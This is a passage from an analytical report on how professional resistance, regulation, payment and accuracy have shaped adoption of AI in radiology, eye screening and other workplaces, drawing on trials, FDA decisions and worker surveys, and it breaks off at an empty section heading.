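The main trial took place in the same kind of clinic, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Judged against specialist readings of more detailed images, the software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

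Eye specialists could lose some routine examinations to the system, but they could also gain patients who needed treatment. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered half of them the AI test during a regular diabetes appointment and referred the rest to an eye specialist. All of those offered the AI test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Patients whose AI test found a problem were much more likely to see a specialist than patients with an ordinary referral.

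Uptake has nevertheless been slow. The tests received their own US billing code in 2021, but *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for them by June 2023, roughly one for every 2,000 Americans with diagnosed diabetes. Use in late 2026 is probably higher, because the database did not contain every claim and clinics now have more products to choose from. But even several times as many tests would reach only a small share of the people who need them.

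### What selling to a neighbouring profession can achieve

Sedasys and IDx-DR both moved a specialist's task to another group of health workers. Abbott's theory that professions compete for work would predict that the group gaining the task welcomes such a tool, and in Toledo and Seattle the gastroenterologists did. But Sedasys still needed an anaesthetist in the building, so anaesthetists kept some control over where and how hospitals could use it. By contrast, a primary care clinic could use IDx-DR to test a patient's eyes with no eye specialist present.

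The rules differ partly because the risks differ. A patient who stops breathing may need help within minutes, while an eye problem missed at one test may be caught at the next. A company can therefore bypass specialists and sell to a neighbouring profession more easily when mistakes are slow to cause harm. The new users still need a reason to buy, because a primary care clinic needs a camera, staff time and enough eligible patients to cover the cost.

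Three devices are too few to show how much payment, professional resistance or product quality matters in general, especially since the devices differed in all three. But the mammogram software spread without improving accuracy, so wide adoption doesn't prove that a tool works. Slow adoption doesn't prove resistance either, since the eye test spread slowly even though its buyers had little to fear from it.

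## How much has resistance slowed AI in radiology?

Radiology has far more AI products than any other medical specialty, so it is a better test of professional resistance than a single device. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Knowable Magazine. Hospitals have kept training radiologists, and their number is still growing.

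### Radiology in 2026

*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, September 2025) reported that US demand for radiologists was at a record high. Newer figures are mostly consistent with this.

| United States | Mousa's figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training posts in diagnostic radiology | 1,208 (2025) | 1,239 (2026) |
| Radiology AI products cleared by the FDA | More than 700 | 1,164 (March 2026) |
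| Radiologists who use AI | 48% (2024) | About half (2026) |

The training figures come from AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, and the product count from RT Medical, a software vendor that tracks the FDA's list. The estimate that half of radiologists use AI is weaker because it comes from an opinion piece, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, by Seth, a radiologist at the company Rad AI, who cites no source for it. If the estimate is roughly right, the number of products has grown much faster than the number of radiologists who use them.

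Radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase was roughly a tenth. Knowable Magazine projects that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

Interest in the career shows one sign of weakening. Hospitals filled all but one of their 1,129 diagnostic training posts in 2022, but left 25 empty in 2026. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) also reported fewer applicants. Some medical students may be worried about AI, but the figures don't show why fewer applied.

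### Why radiologists kept their jobs

A shortage of radiologists protects their jobs, but it should also make hospitals more eager to buy software that does some of the work. Why the software has spread slowly therefore needs a different explanation from why the jobs have survived.

Staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time reading scans, according to a 2012 study that Mousa cites. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software halved their reading time, they would save 18% of their working week and could handle about 22% more patients. The saving would be much larger for radiologists who work remotely and read scans nearly all day, or at a clinic like Dr. Lind's.

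Demand for scans has also grown quickly enough to absorb savings of that size. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans once the results came back faster, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study that found the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020.

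Hinton's forecast about jobs would therefore probably have failed even if every radiologist had welcomed AI.

### Why hospitals don't use the software more

Software that reads scans well in one hospital can do much worse in another. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, partly because equipment differs and partly because training images leave out blurry or ambiguous cases. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Developers often miss such problems because they test too narrowly. Of the developers who reported in 2024 how many hospitals their test data came from, 38% had used only one.

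Newer systems still need local adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a scan because the new images differed so much from the old ones.

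A wider review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined results on AI accuracy, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. A hospital therefore has good reason to insist on its own trial before buying, even if the radiologist who runs the trial does not want the software.

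Accurate software can also be inconvenient. Most of the products Mousa describes detect one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. This is starting to change. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product that marks several kinds of abnormality. But the radiologist must still check each mark, and Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down for this reason.

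Hospitals often have to pay for AI software themselves. Medicare's extra fee helped the older mammogram software spread, but in January 2026 newer AI had only two permanent billing codes, according to TriMed's *American College of Radiology (ACR)*. Malpractice insurance is another obstacle to unsupervised use. Many contracts now cover a reading only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it, and one insurer sells a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

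The FDA also treats unsupervised software much more strictly. Makers of software that assists a radiologist must show that it performs as well as a similar product already on the market, and makers of software that works alone must also show that it will refuse scans it cannot handle, such as blurry ones. On 1 April 2026 the FDA turned down a request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance and the risk of false results (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). But the agency has also agreed to speed up its review of some radiology AI. In June it gave "breakthrough" status, which brings faster review but is not an approval, to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced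 the same status for its own drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

Patients' wishes have probably mattered little so far, because patients rarely choose who reads their scans. Seth writes that patients largely prefer AI as a second reader, but cites no survey. Their views could matter more if screening programmes asked women to accept a result that no doctor had checked.

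### What radiologists' societies asked for

The clearest organised opposition came in 2020, when the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to wait before developing a route to approval for software that reads scans on its own, including software that only identifies normal scans. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they objected because such software often performed poorly on varied groups of patients and nobody had a reliable way to check that it stayed accurate over time. Later evidence has supported both concerns.

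The societies also wanted the FDA to wait until supervised software was in wider use. This would have given radiologists some control over the timing, because they decide whether to use that software.

They did support one kind of autonomous software, which would look for conditions such as osteoporosis in scans taken for another reason and alert the patient's other doctors. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the finding can get lost in a long report. The software would add a service without taking paid work from radiologists, so Abbott's theory of jurisdiction would predict their support. But this software is also safer, because a patient whose osteoporosis it misses is no worse off than before.

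In 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first guidelines for using AI in imaging, as The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* reported. The draft put to the council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, defined a qualified user as a doctor who could do the same work without the software. That makes sense if the user has to catch the software's mistakes, but it also means that a family doctor could not use AI to take over chest X-rays from a radiologist. The document is not a legal standard, but it could influence hospitals' rules.

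### Trials of leaving scans unread

The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening kept radiologists involved in every case. Researchers in Sweden assigned 105,915 women either to usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

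Software that finds more cancers at screening might still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screenings over two years. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for low-risk scans, at least with this software in Sweden.

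A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further. Its AI cleared low-risk mammograms with no radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the results, published on 19 March 2026:

| | Two radiologists | AI clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
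| Women called back for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | – | 63.6% lower |

For every 10,000 women, the AI method found about ten more cancers and called back about 70 more women. Cancer detection rose with ordinary mammograms but not with the newer three-dimensional kind. The increase may also have come from the help radiologists got with the remaining scans. If so, a hospital that used AI only to clear normal scans would save time but might not find more cancers.

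In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist. All other scans still go to at least one radiologist. Vara monitors each site's cancer detection, callbacks and equipment, and returns the site to full human reading if the results fall outside set limits.

The certification does not show whether the method is safe in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that Vara's main study tested a different use of the software. In that study of 461,818 women in Germany, described in *PRAIM Studie*, the software labelled some scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt unsupervised reading immediately, and MedTech Dive reports that the rollout will depend on each country's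 guidelines.

Chest X-rays are another candidate. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software could clear an average of 42% of scans without a radiologist. The software caught 97.8% of abnormal scans. Radiologists in other studies caught between 53.6% and 95.5%, but they read different scans, so the figures are not directly comparable.

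### The dispute in New York

Six days after the Spanish results appeared, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, told a panel that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulations allowed it. He proposed having AI read mammograms and X-rays first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, Katz pointed to the growing use of AI for these scans, the rising cost of radiologists and the chance to screen more women. He cites no trial in the article. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, agreed that replacing radiologists would be "a game-changer".

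David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, made the narrower claim that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from his health system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

Few women at a screening have cancer. In Spain, two radiologists found 63 cancers per 10,000 women, so a programme that declared every woman healthy without looking at her scan would be wrong only about 63 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 would still be remarkably good. In Sweden, about 18 women in 10,000 developed cancer between screenings even though two radiologists had read their scans, though some of those cancers would have been too small to see at the time. Lubarsky may have been counting errors over a shorter period, or in some other way that makes the rate look lower.

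Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". The Spanish results make his claim hard to defend for low-risk mammograms, though it may be true of more complex scans. The union for doctors in Katz's hospitals was more measured, and welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but not technology that replaces it (Quee, 2026, *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*).

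Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, said in a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiology staff cost less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save at most $92 million a year, while the department expects to be short of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner is right that the savings would not close that gap, but even a fraction of $92 million would still help a public hospital. Radiology's small share of spending helps explain why most hospital executives have not made replacing radiologists a priority.

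Everyone in this argument had something to gain. Katz and Scott need to cut costs, Suhail and Brunner are radiologists, and Seth, who also replied to Katz, works for a company that sells AI to radiologists. The trials support letting AI clear some low-risk mammograms, with careful monitoring, but not replacing "a great deal of radiologists", because they provide little evidence about CT, MRI and the rest of the job.

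### How much of the delay is due to resistance?

Radiologists have much more influence over some of the obstacles than others.

| Obstacle | Radiologists' influence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in new hospitals | Little, though they can provide scans and run local tests |
| Work other than reading | Some, because they help to define the job |
| Demand for scans | Little, because other doctors order most of them |
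| Payment | Some, because doctors' societies help to shape billing codes |
| Liability | Little over insurers, but they can refuse to sign for the software |
| Rules on unsupervised reading | Considerable, through expert advice and lobbying |
| Patients' wishes | Some, because patients may ask their doctors about AI |

Resistance probably explains only a small part of the delay in adopting software that assists radiologists. The profession's main societies support such tools, and the FDA has cleared more than a thousand of them. Low payment and limited usefulness are enough to explain why many radiologists don't use them. Some radiologists may also be quietly ignoring software that works, but the adoption figures cannot show how many.

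Resistance may have mattered more for unsupervised reading. If the societies had encouraged the FDA in 2020 instead of asking it to wait, companies might have started trials in the United States sooner. But until March 2026 there was little good evidence for leaving mammograms unread by radiologists, and even the first European certification did not come until six months later. American societies have no formal power in Europe, so their opposition is unlikely to be the main reason unsupervised reading took so long to arrive there. European radiologists may have slowed it too, though a shortage of radiologists gave screening programmes a strong reason to want it.

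Nobody has measured the delay directly. A reasonable guess is that resistance has delayed AI by anywhere from nothing to a few years for low-risk mammograms, and by very little for most other scans. Its effect could grow now that better evidence exists. If follow-up studies show that AI misses no more cancers than radiologists do, and New York still requires a radiologist to read every low-risk mammogram, doubts about the software will be a much weaker explanation for the rule.

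## How common is resistance to AI at work today?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of workers who resist AI ranges from about one in ten to nearly all, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as resistance. Adoption figures for radiology could not show how many radiologists quietly ignore software that works. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, but people don't always know or admit why they avoid a tool.

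### The survey that found "sabotage"

The best-known figure comes from Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses. It announced in April that 29% of employees surveyed, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. According to TechCentral, Writer commissioned the survey from the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The firm questioned 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives in December 2025 and January 2026.

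Writer's press release gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. Only the third is clearly resistance. Someone who pastes a contract into ChatGPT because the company's own chatbot is worse may be breaking a security rule, but they still want to use AI. The page promoting the full report, Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), leaves out the examples and describes the 29% as "actively sabotaging" the strategy.

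The previous year's survey, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), counted 31% of 800 employees as saboteurs, a figure that depends heavily on how sabotage is defined.

| What employees admitted to | Share |
|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% |
| Using AI tools that their employer does not permit | 20% |
| Knowing about an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% |
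| Refusing to use AI tools or their output | About 10% |
| Refusing AI training | About 10% |
| Deliberately producing poor output | About 10% |
| Tampering with performance figures to make AI look bad | About 10% |

If these are shares of all employees, as the wording suggests, most of the "saboteurs" had used an unapproved tool. The last four rows describe real resistance. Since one person could have done several of the things in those rows, the share who did at least one could be from a tenth to nearly a third.

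Other answers in the same survey suggest that many employees were keen to use AI, with 35% paying for their own AI tools because their employer did not provide the ones they wanted. A separate poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, reported by ASIS International, found that 43% shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, which Writer's definition would also count as sabotage.

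Writer sells a platform that lets IT departments control how staff use AI, so it benefits when executives worry about unapproved tools. But its survey could also understate how common resistance is, because it included only employees who already used generative AI at work, which excluded anyone who refused it completely.

Press coverage linked the sabotage to workers' fear of losing their jobs. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reported that 30% of the self-described saboteurs gave that reason, or about 9% of all employees surveyed. Nearly as many cited security risks (28%), a loss of value or creativity (26%) or their company's poor AI strategy (26%). In the 2025 survey, the loss of value or creativity came first, at 33%. This fits Jacobs's finding that only about a quarter of workers value their job mainly for the pay.

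### Employees who have AI and don't use it

Gallup's February 2026 survey was much larger, with 23,717 US employees. Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that half of them used AI in their job at least a few times a year, but only 13% used it daily. Not all of the other half were resisting AI. Only 41% of employees said their organisation had adopted it, and it has little use in some jobs.

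Resistance is better studied among people whose employer provides AI. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp compared the reasons given by those who never used it with the reasons given by those who used it infrequently.

| Reason | Never use AI | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worry about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Are ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
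| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

People could give more than one reason, and some reasons are hard to interpret. Someone might call themselves ethically opposed to AI because companies trained it on other people's work, or because a colleague could lose their job to it. Someone who says they prefer the present way of working might be used to it, or might be afraid and putting it politely.

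The doubts about usefulness often come from experience. Fortune (2026) interviewed a lawyer who had tried AI for legal research, including tools made for lawyers, and found that it invented information. She worried that judges would punish lawyers who submitted false citations. She would have these concerns about quality and liability even if her own job were safe.

Managers seem to influence how often employees use AI. Gallup found that among employees with access to AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. The support may have encouraged employees to use AI, or managers may support it mostly where it is already useful. Gallup sells employers advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the first explanation.

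### Which tasks would workers hand over?

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about particular tasks. They recruited the workers between January and May 2025 through LinkedIn, the freelance site Upwork and the survey site Prolific. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

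The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Strong feelings were uncommon, with about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. By far the most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. But that benefit depends on the worker keeping the job, and an employer might prefer to cut the hours instead.

The workers also described aloud how they imagined using AI in their daily work, and 28.0% of them expressed fear, concern or some other negative feeling. The researchers used a language model to sort these concerns into topics.

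| Main concern | Share of those with concerns | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI is inaccurate, incapable or unreliable | 45.0% | About 13% |
| AI will take their job | 23.0% | About 6% |
| AI lacks human qualities | 16.3% | About 5% |

Distrust of AI was therefore about twice as common as fear for jobs. The question may have contributed to this, because asking people how they would use AI invites comments on whether it works. The answers also date from early 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026. Fear for jobs has probably grown since then. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

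People who find work through Upwork and Prolific are also more comfortable with computers than most workers. The sample had a similar mix of industries to the US workforce, but that does not correct for the difference.

### What the public would accept

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

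People still rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists because they thought using a machine for such work was wrong, however well it performed. Friis and Riley classify only a small group of occupations as off limits in this way.

Friis and Riley surveyed the public rather than the professionals whose work would be automated. Someone who isn't an accountant gives up nothing by supporting the automation of accountancy. The public's answers may help predict what clients would buy or what voters would allow, but they are little help in predicting how accountants would behave if their firm asked them to test the software.

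The second rating also asked people to assume that the AI was better, which is often what the profession and the vendor disagree about in a real dispute. People who would accept a superior AI may still side with their doctors when the doctors say that a product is not superior.

### Artists who refuse openly

Some of the strongest opposition comes from people who already compete with AI for paid work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers, animators and other visual artists. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 99% disliked it. Four-fifths believed they were competing with it, and 54% thought it had reduced their income.

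The artists refused AI in several ways. One stopped updating Photoshop and kept switching off its new AI features, while another gave up all of Adobe's software. Others chose clients who wanted work made by people. Only 12% belonged to a labour organisation, so most acted without the protection of a union contract.

Some artists had a commercial reason to refuse AI. One illustrator said that art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it, and many clients objected to it because of copyright, quality or reputation. Artists with ordinary jobs were more likely to face pressure to use it. One artist's former boss had warned that employees who wanted a future at the company needed to "embrace" AI.

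Self-interest and principle are hard to separate here. One artist stopped using image generators after learning that their makers had used artists' work without permission. The artist was objecting to a wrong, but also to a competitor built from that work. Other artists never got usable results from the tools.

The survey probably exaggerates how common refusal is. The first author, a professional illustrator, recruited people at a convention and through trusted artists and online contacts. The invitation described a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which would attract people with a grievance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their sample represents all professional artists.

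### Hiding AI use, and faking it

People may also avoid AI because of how using it makes them look. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 American freelancers for a half-hour job categorizing images. For each image, the worker chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change the answer. The job paid $10, and the best performers could be rehired at double the rate, depending partly on a rating from a human-resources specialist.

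Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. In the first, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. In the second, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI help.

Workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those whose use was private. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The results were no different for a third group, whose AI use was also visible but who knew the specialist had heard about their strong record on Upwork.

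The workers' concern turned out to be reasonable. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another. Although their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner was, they penalised a worker slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

Because Almog assigned the groups at random, the experiment is much better evidence of a cause than any of the surveys. But the effect was fairly small, and the participants were freelancers sorting images for a stranger, with no profession to defend. A radiologist might worry more about seeming to depend on a machine, because radiologists earn their colleagues' respect by reading scans well.

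Where managers demand that people use AI, workers have an incentive to pretend they do. Harvard Business School professors Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang describe this symbolic adoption in HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*. Narayandas described the employees' attitude as "I will smile, but I will not adopt." He had seen the same thing when companies introduced the first sales software and salespeople refused to enter data that might reveal how they won deals.

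Narayandas and Zhang attribute this behaviour to a threat to people's professional identity. For example, a recruiter might keep the same title and salary while an AI chooses the shortlist, does the first evaluation and recommends whom to advance. The explanation is plausible, but they give no estimate of their own of how many employees behave this way. They mention that nearly a third of employees are sabotaging their company's AI strategy, which appears to be Writer's figure again.

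The closest thing to a measurement is Writer's 2025 survey, in which a tenth of employees admitted to producing poor output on purpose and a similar share admitted to tampering with performance figures. Executives may be doing something similar, since 75% of them said in Writer's 2026 survey that their company's AI strategy was more for show than for guidance.

These pressures also make people's reports of their own AI use unreliable. Sixty per cent of the executives in Writer's survey planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, so workers have good reason to exaggerate their use when their employer surveys them. But Almog cites an experiment in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey because they thought using AI would look bad.

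Self-reports are more useful for learning what people believe. If 43% of non-users call themselves ethically opposed, a manager should expect ethical objections, even if people also have other reasons for objecting. To find out how common symbolic adoption is, a researcher would need to compare the AI's drafts with the finished work and judge whether the people who discarded the drafts were right to.

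### Have the feared job losses happened?

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, workers estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Most did not think they were in much danger. More than half of those who did not use AI at work put their risk below 5%, and a smaller group with very high estimates raised the average. Gallup's February survey instead measured the share of employees who thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, which was 18%.

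People who used AI more were more afraid of it. The average estimate was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users in the same broad occupation, the estimate was about three percentage points higher with an extra ten hours of use a week. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn from experience how much of their job AI can do. People in threatened jobs may also have more reason to use it. In either case, vendors can't assume that fear will fade once people have tried the product.

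So far, few workers say they have lost a job to AI. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reported a Gallup finding that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) described a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI. These results are further apart than they look, because 1% of laid-off workers is a far smaller group than 3% of workers. Neither is very reliable, because an employer may call a layoff a restructuring without mentioning AI, and a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another.

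Hartley and colleagues also looked for job losses in a monthly government survey of households and in job advertisements. They compared occupations in which AI could speed up many tasks with those in which it could speed up few, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were destroying jobs, the first group should have done worse after the release. They found no statistically significant effect on job advertisements or on the rate at which people became unemployed.

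That result is weaker than it sounds. For every additional ten percentage points of AI use that Hartley and colleagues predicted in an occupation, job advertisements fell by 2.7%, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 8%. The same data are also consistent with a rise of up to a third in the monthly rate of job loss. The advertisements run only to February 2025. With a different measure of exposure, from the AI company Anthropic, advertisements fell by a significant 11%. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because the measure relies on how people actually use AI, and companies that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use it more.

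Hartley and colleagues, however, point to several papers that report negative effects on young and entry-level workers. One of them, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025), used US résumés and job advertisements and found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI relative to those that did not. This was mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. The comparison cannot rule out that the adopters had other reasons to hire less.

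The two studies are compatible, because a company can shrink without laying anyone off. Hartley and colleagues found no clear rise in layoffs, and they counted all the job advertisements in an occupation together, which could hide a fall in junior hiring. It is also too soon to say that workers were wrong, because those who answered in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028.

If AI did cause the fall in junior hiring, it has mainly hurt people trying to enter an occupation, who also bore most of the losses after New York's printers won their guarantees. Employees who fear a layoff may be safer than they think. Surveys of employees leave out graduates who never got a first job, some of whom AI may already have harmed.

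## Are professionals fair judges of tools that threaten them?

Employers often ask employees who fear for their jobs to test AI software, and those employees may be the only people who can test it well. A radiologist will notice that an AI-drafted report has missed a fracture, which a hospital manager usually won't. But the radiologist may lose income if the drafts are good.

### Experts who judge their own field

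The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, faces a similar dilemma when it asks scientists to score grant applications, because the scientists who understand an application best often work in the same area. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied nearly 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an application if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work.

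Li then compared the scores with the research the applicants later published, whether or not they had won the grant. Close reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. They were also biased, and one additional close reviewer raised an application's chance of funding by about 2.2% for reasons unrelated to its quality. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, and Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2% to 3%.

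*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier draft of the study, makes explicit that this bias favoured the reviewer's own area. The study is therefore an imperfect guide to AI tools, which may take work away from that area. By analogy, radiologists might be too generous to software that expands radiology and too harsh on software that replaces them.

Experts can be hard on work close to their own. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) asked 142 researchers to score 15 grant proposals, and the researchers gave lower scores to those nearer their own expertise. They may have been guarding their territory or may just have noticed more flaws, so a low score from an expert is not enough to show bias.

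### When is a biased expert the better judge?

Suppose a tool that drafts radiology reports deserves 80 points out of 100. An insider such as Dr. Lind would give it 70 on average, a bias of 10 points, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) of 5. An outsider with no stake and less knowledge would give it 80 on average, but with a standard deviation of 15. Statisticians often combine the two kinds of error like this:

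mean squared error = bias² + standard deviation²

An insider with a bias of 10 points and a random error of 5 points has a mean squared error of 10² + 5² = 125. An outsider with no bias but a random error of 15 points has a mean squared error of 0² + 15² = 225, so the biased insider is the more accurate judge. The insider remains more accurate until their bias exceeds about 14 points. If a blinded evaluation halved the bias, the insider's error would fall to 5² + 5² = 50.

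But a hospital has to decide whether to buy the tool, and the judge with the smaller error does not always make the better decision. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and the scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how often each judge would approve a good tool that deserves 80 and a bad tool that deserves 70.

| Judge | Mean squared error | Approves the good tool | Approves the bad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
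| One insider | 125 | 16% | 0.1% |
| One outsider | 225 | 63% | 37% |
| One insider, with bias halved | 50 | 50% | 2% |
| Average of nine insiders | 103 | 0.1% | Almost never |
| Average of nine outsiders | 25 | 84% | 16% |

The insider rejects the good tool about five times out of six. A committee of nine insiders rejects it almost every time, because averaging their scores removes their random differences but not their shared bias. Nine outsiders do much better, provided they make different mistakes. If none of them knows that surgical staples can look like bleeding on a scan, averaging will not correct the resulting mistake.

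But the insider almost never approves the bad tool. A hospital might reasonably prefer the insider to judge a machine that could kill someone, and a less biased judge for software that only formats reports. These figures are invented, and the balance would differ by profession and product.

### Products that nobody submits

A biased judge can also discourage people from trying. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* quotes Li on a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field and so puts less effort into her work and her application. Studies of submitted applications can't measure this harm.

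Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found signs of something similar in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died during their careers with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a leading scientist died, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in the field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

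Few of the stars controlled journals or grant committees when they died, so they had mostly not kept these outsiders away directly. The outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist or expected a cold reception from the star's colleagues. A small AI company might likewise avoid a speciality whose leading doctors oppose automation, even if those doctors would test its product fairly.

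### How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion

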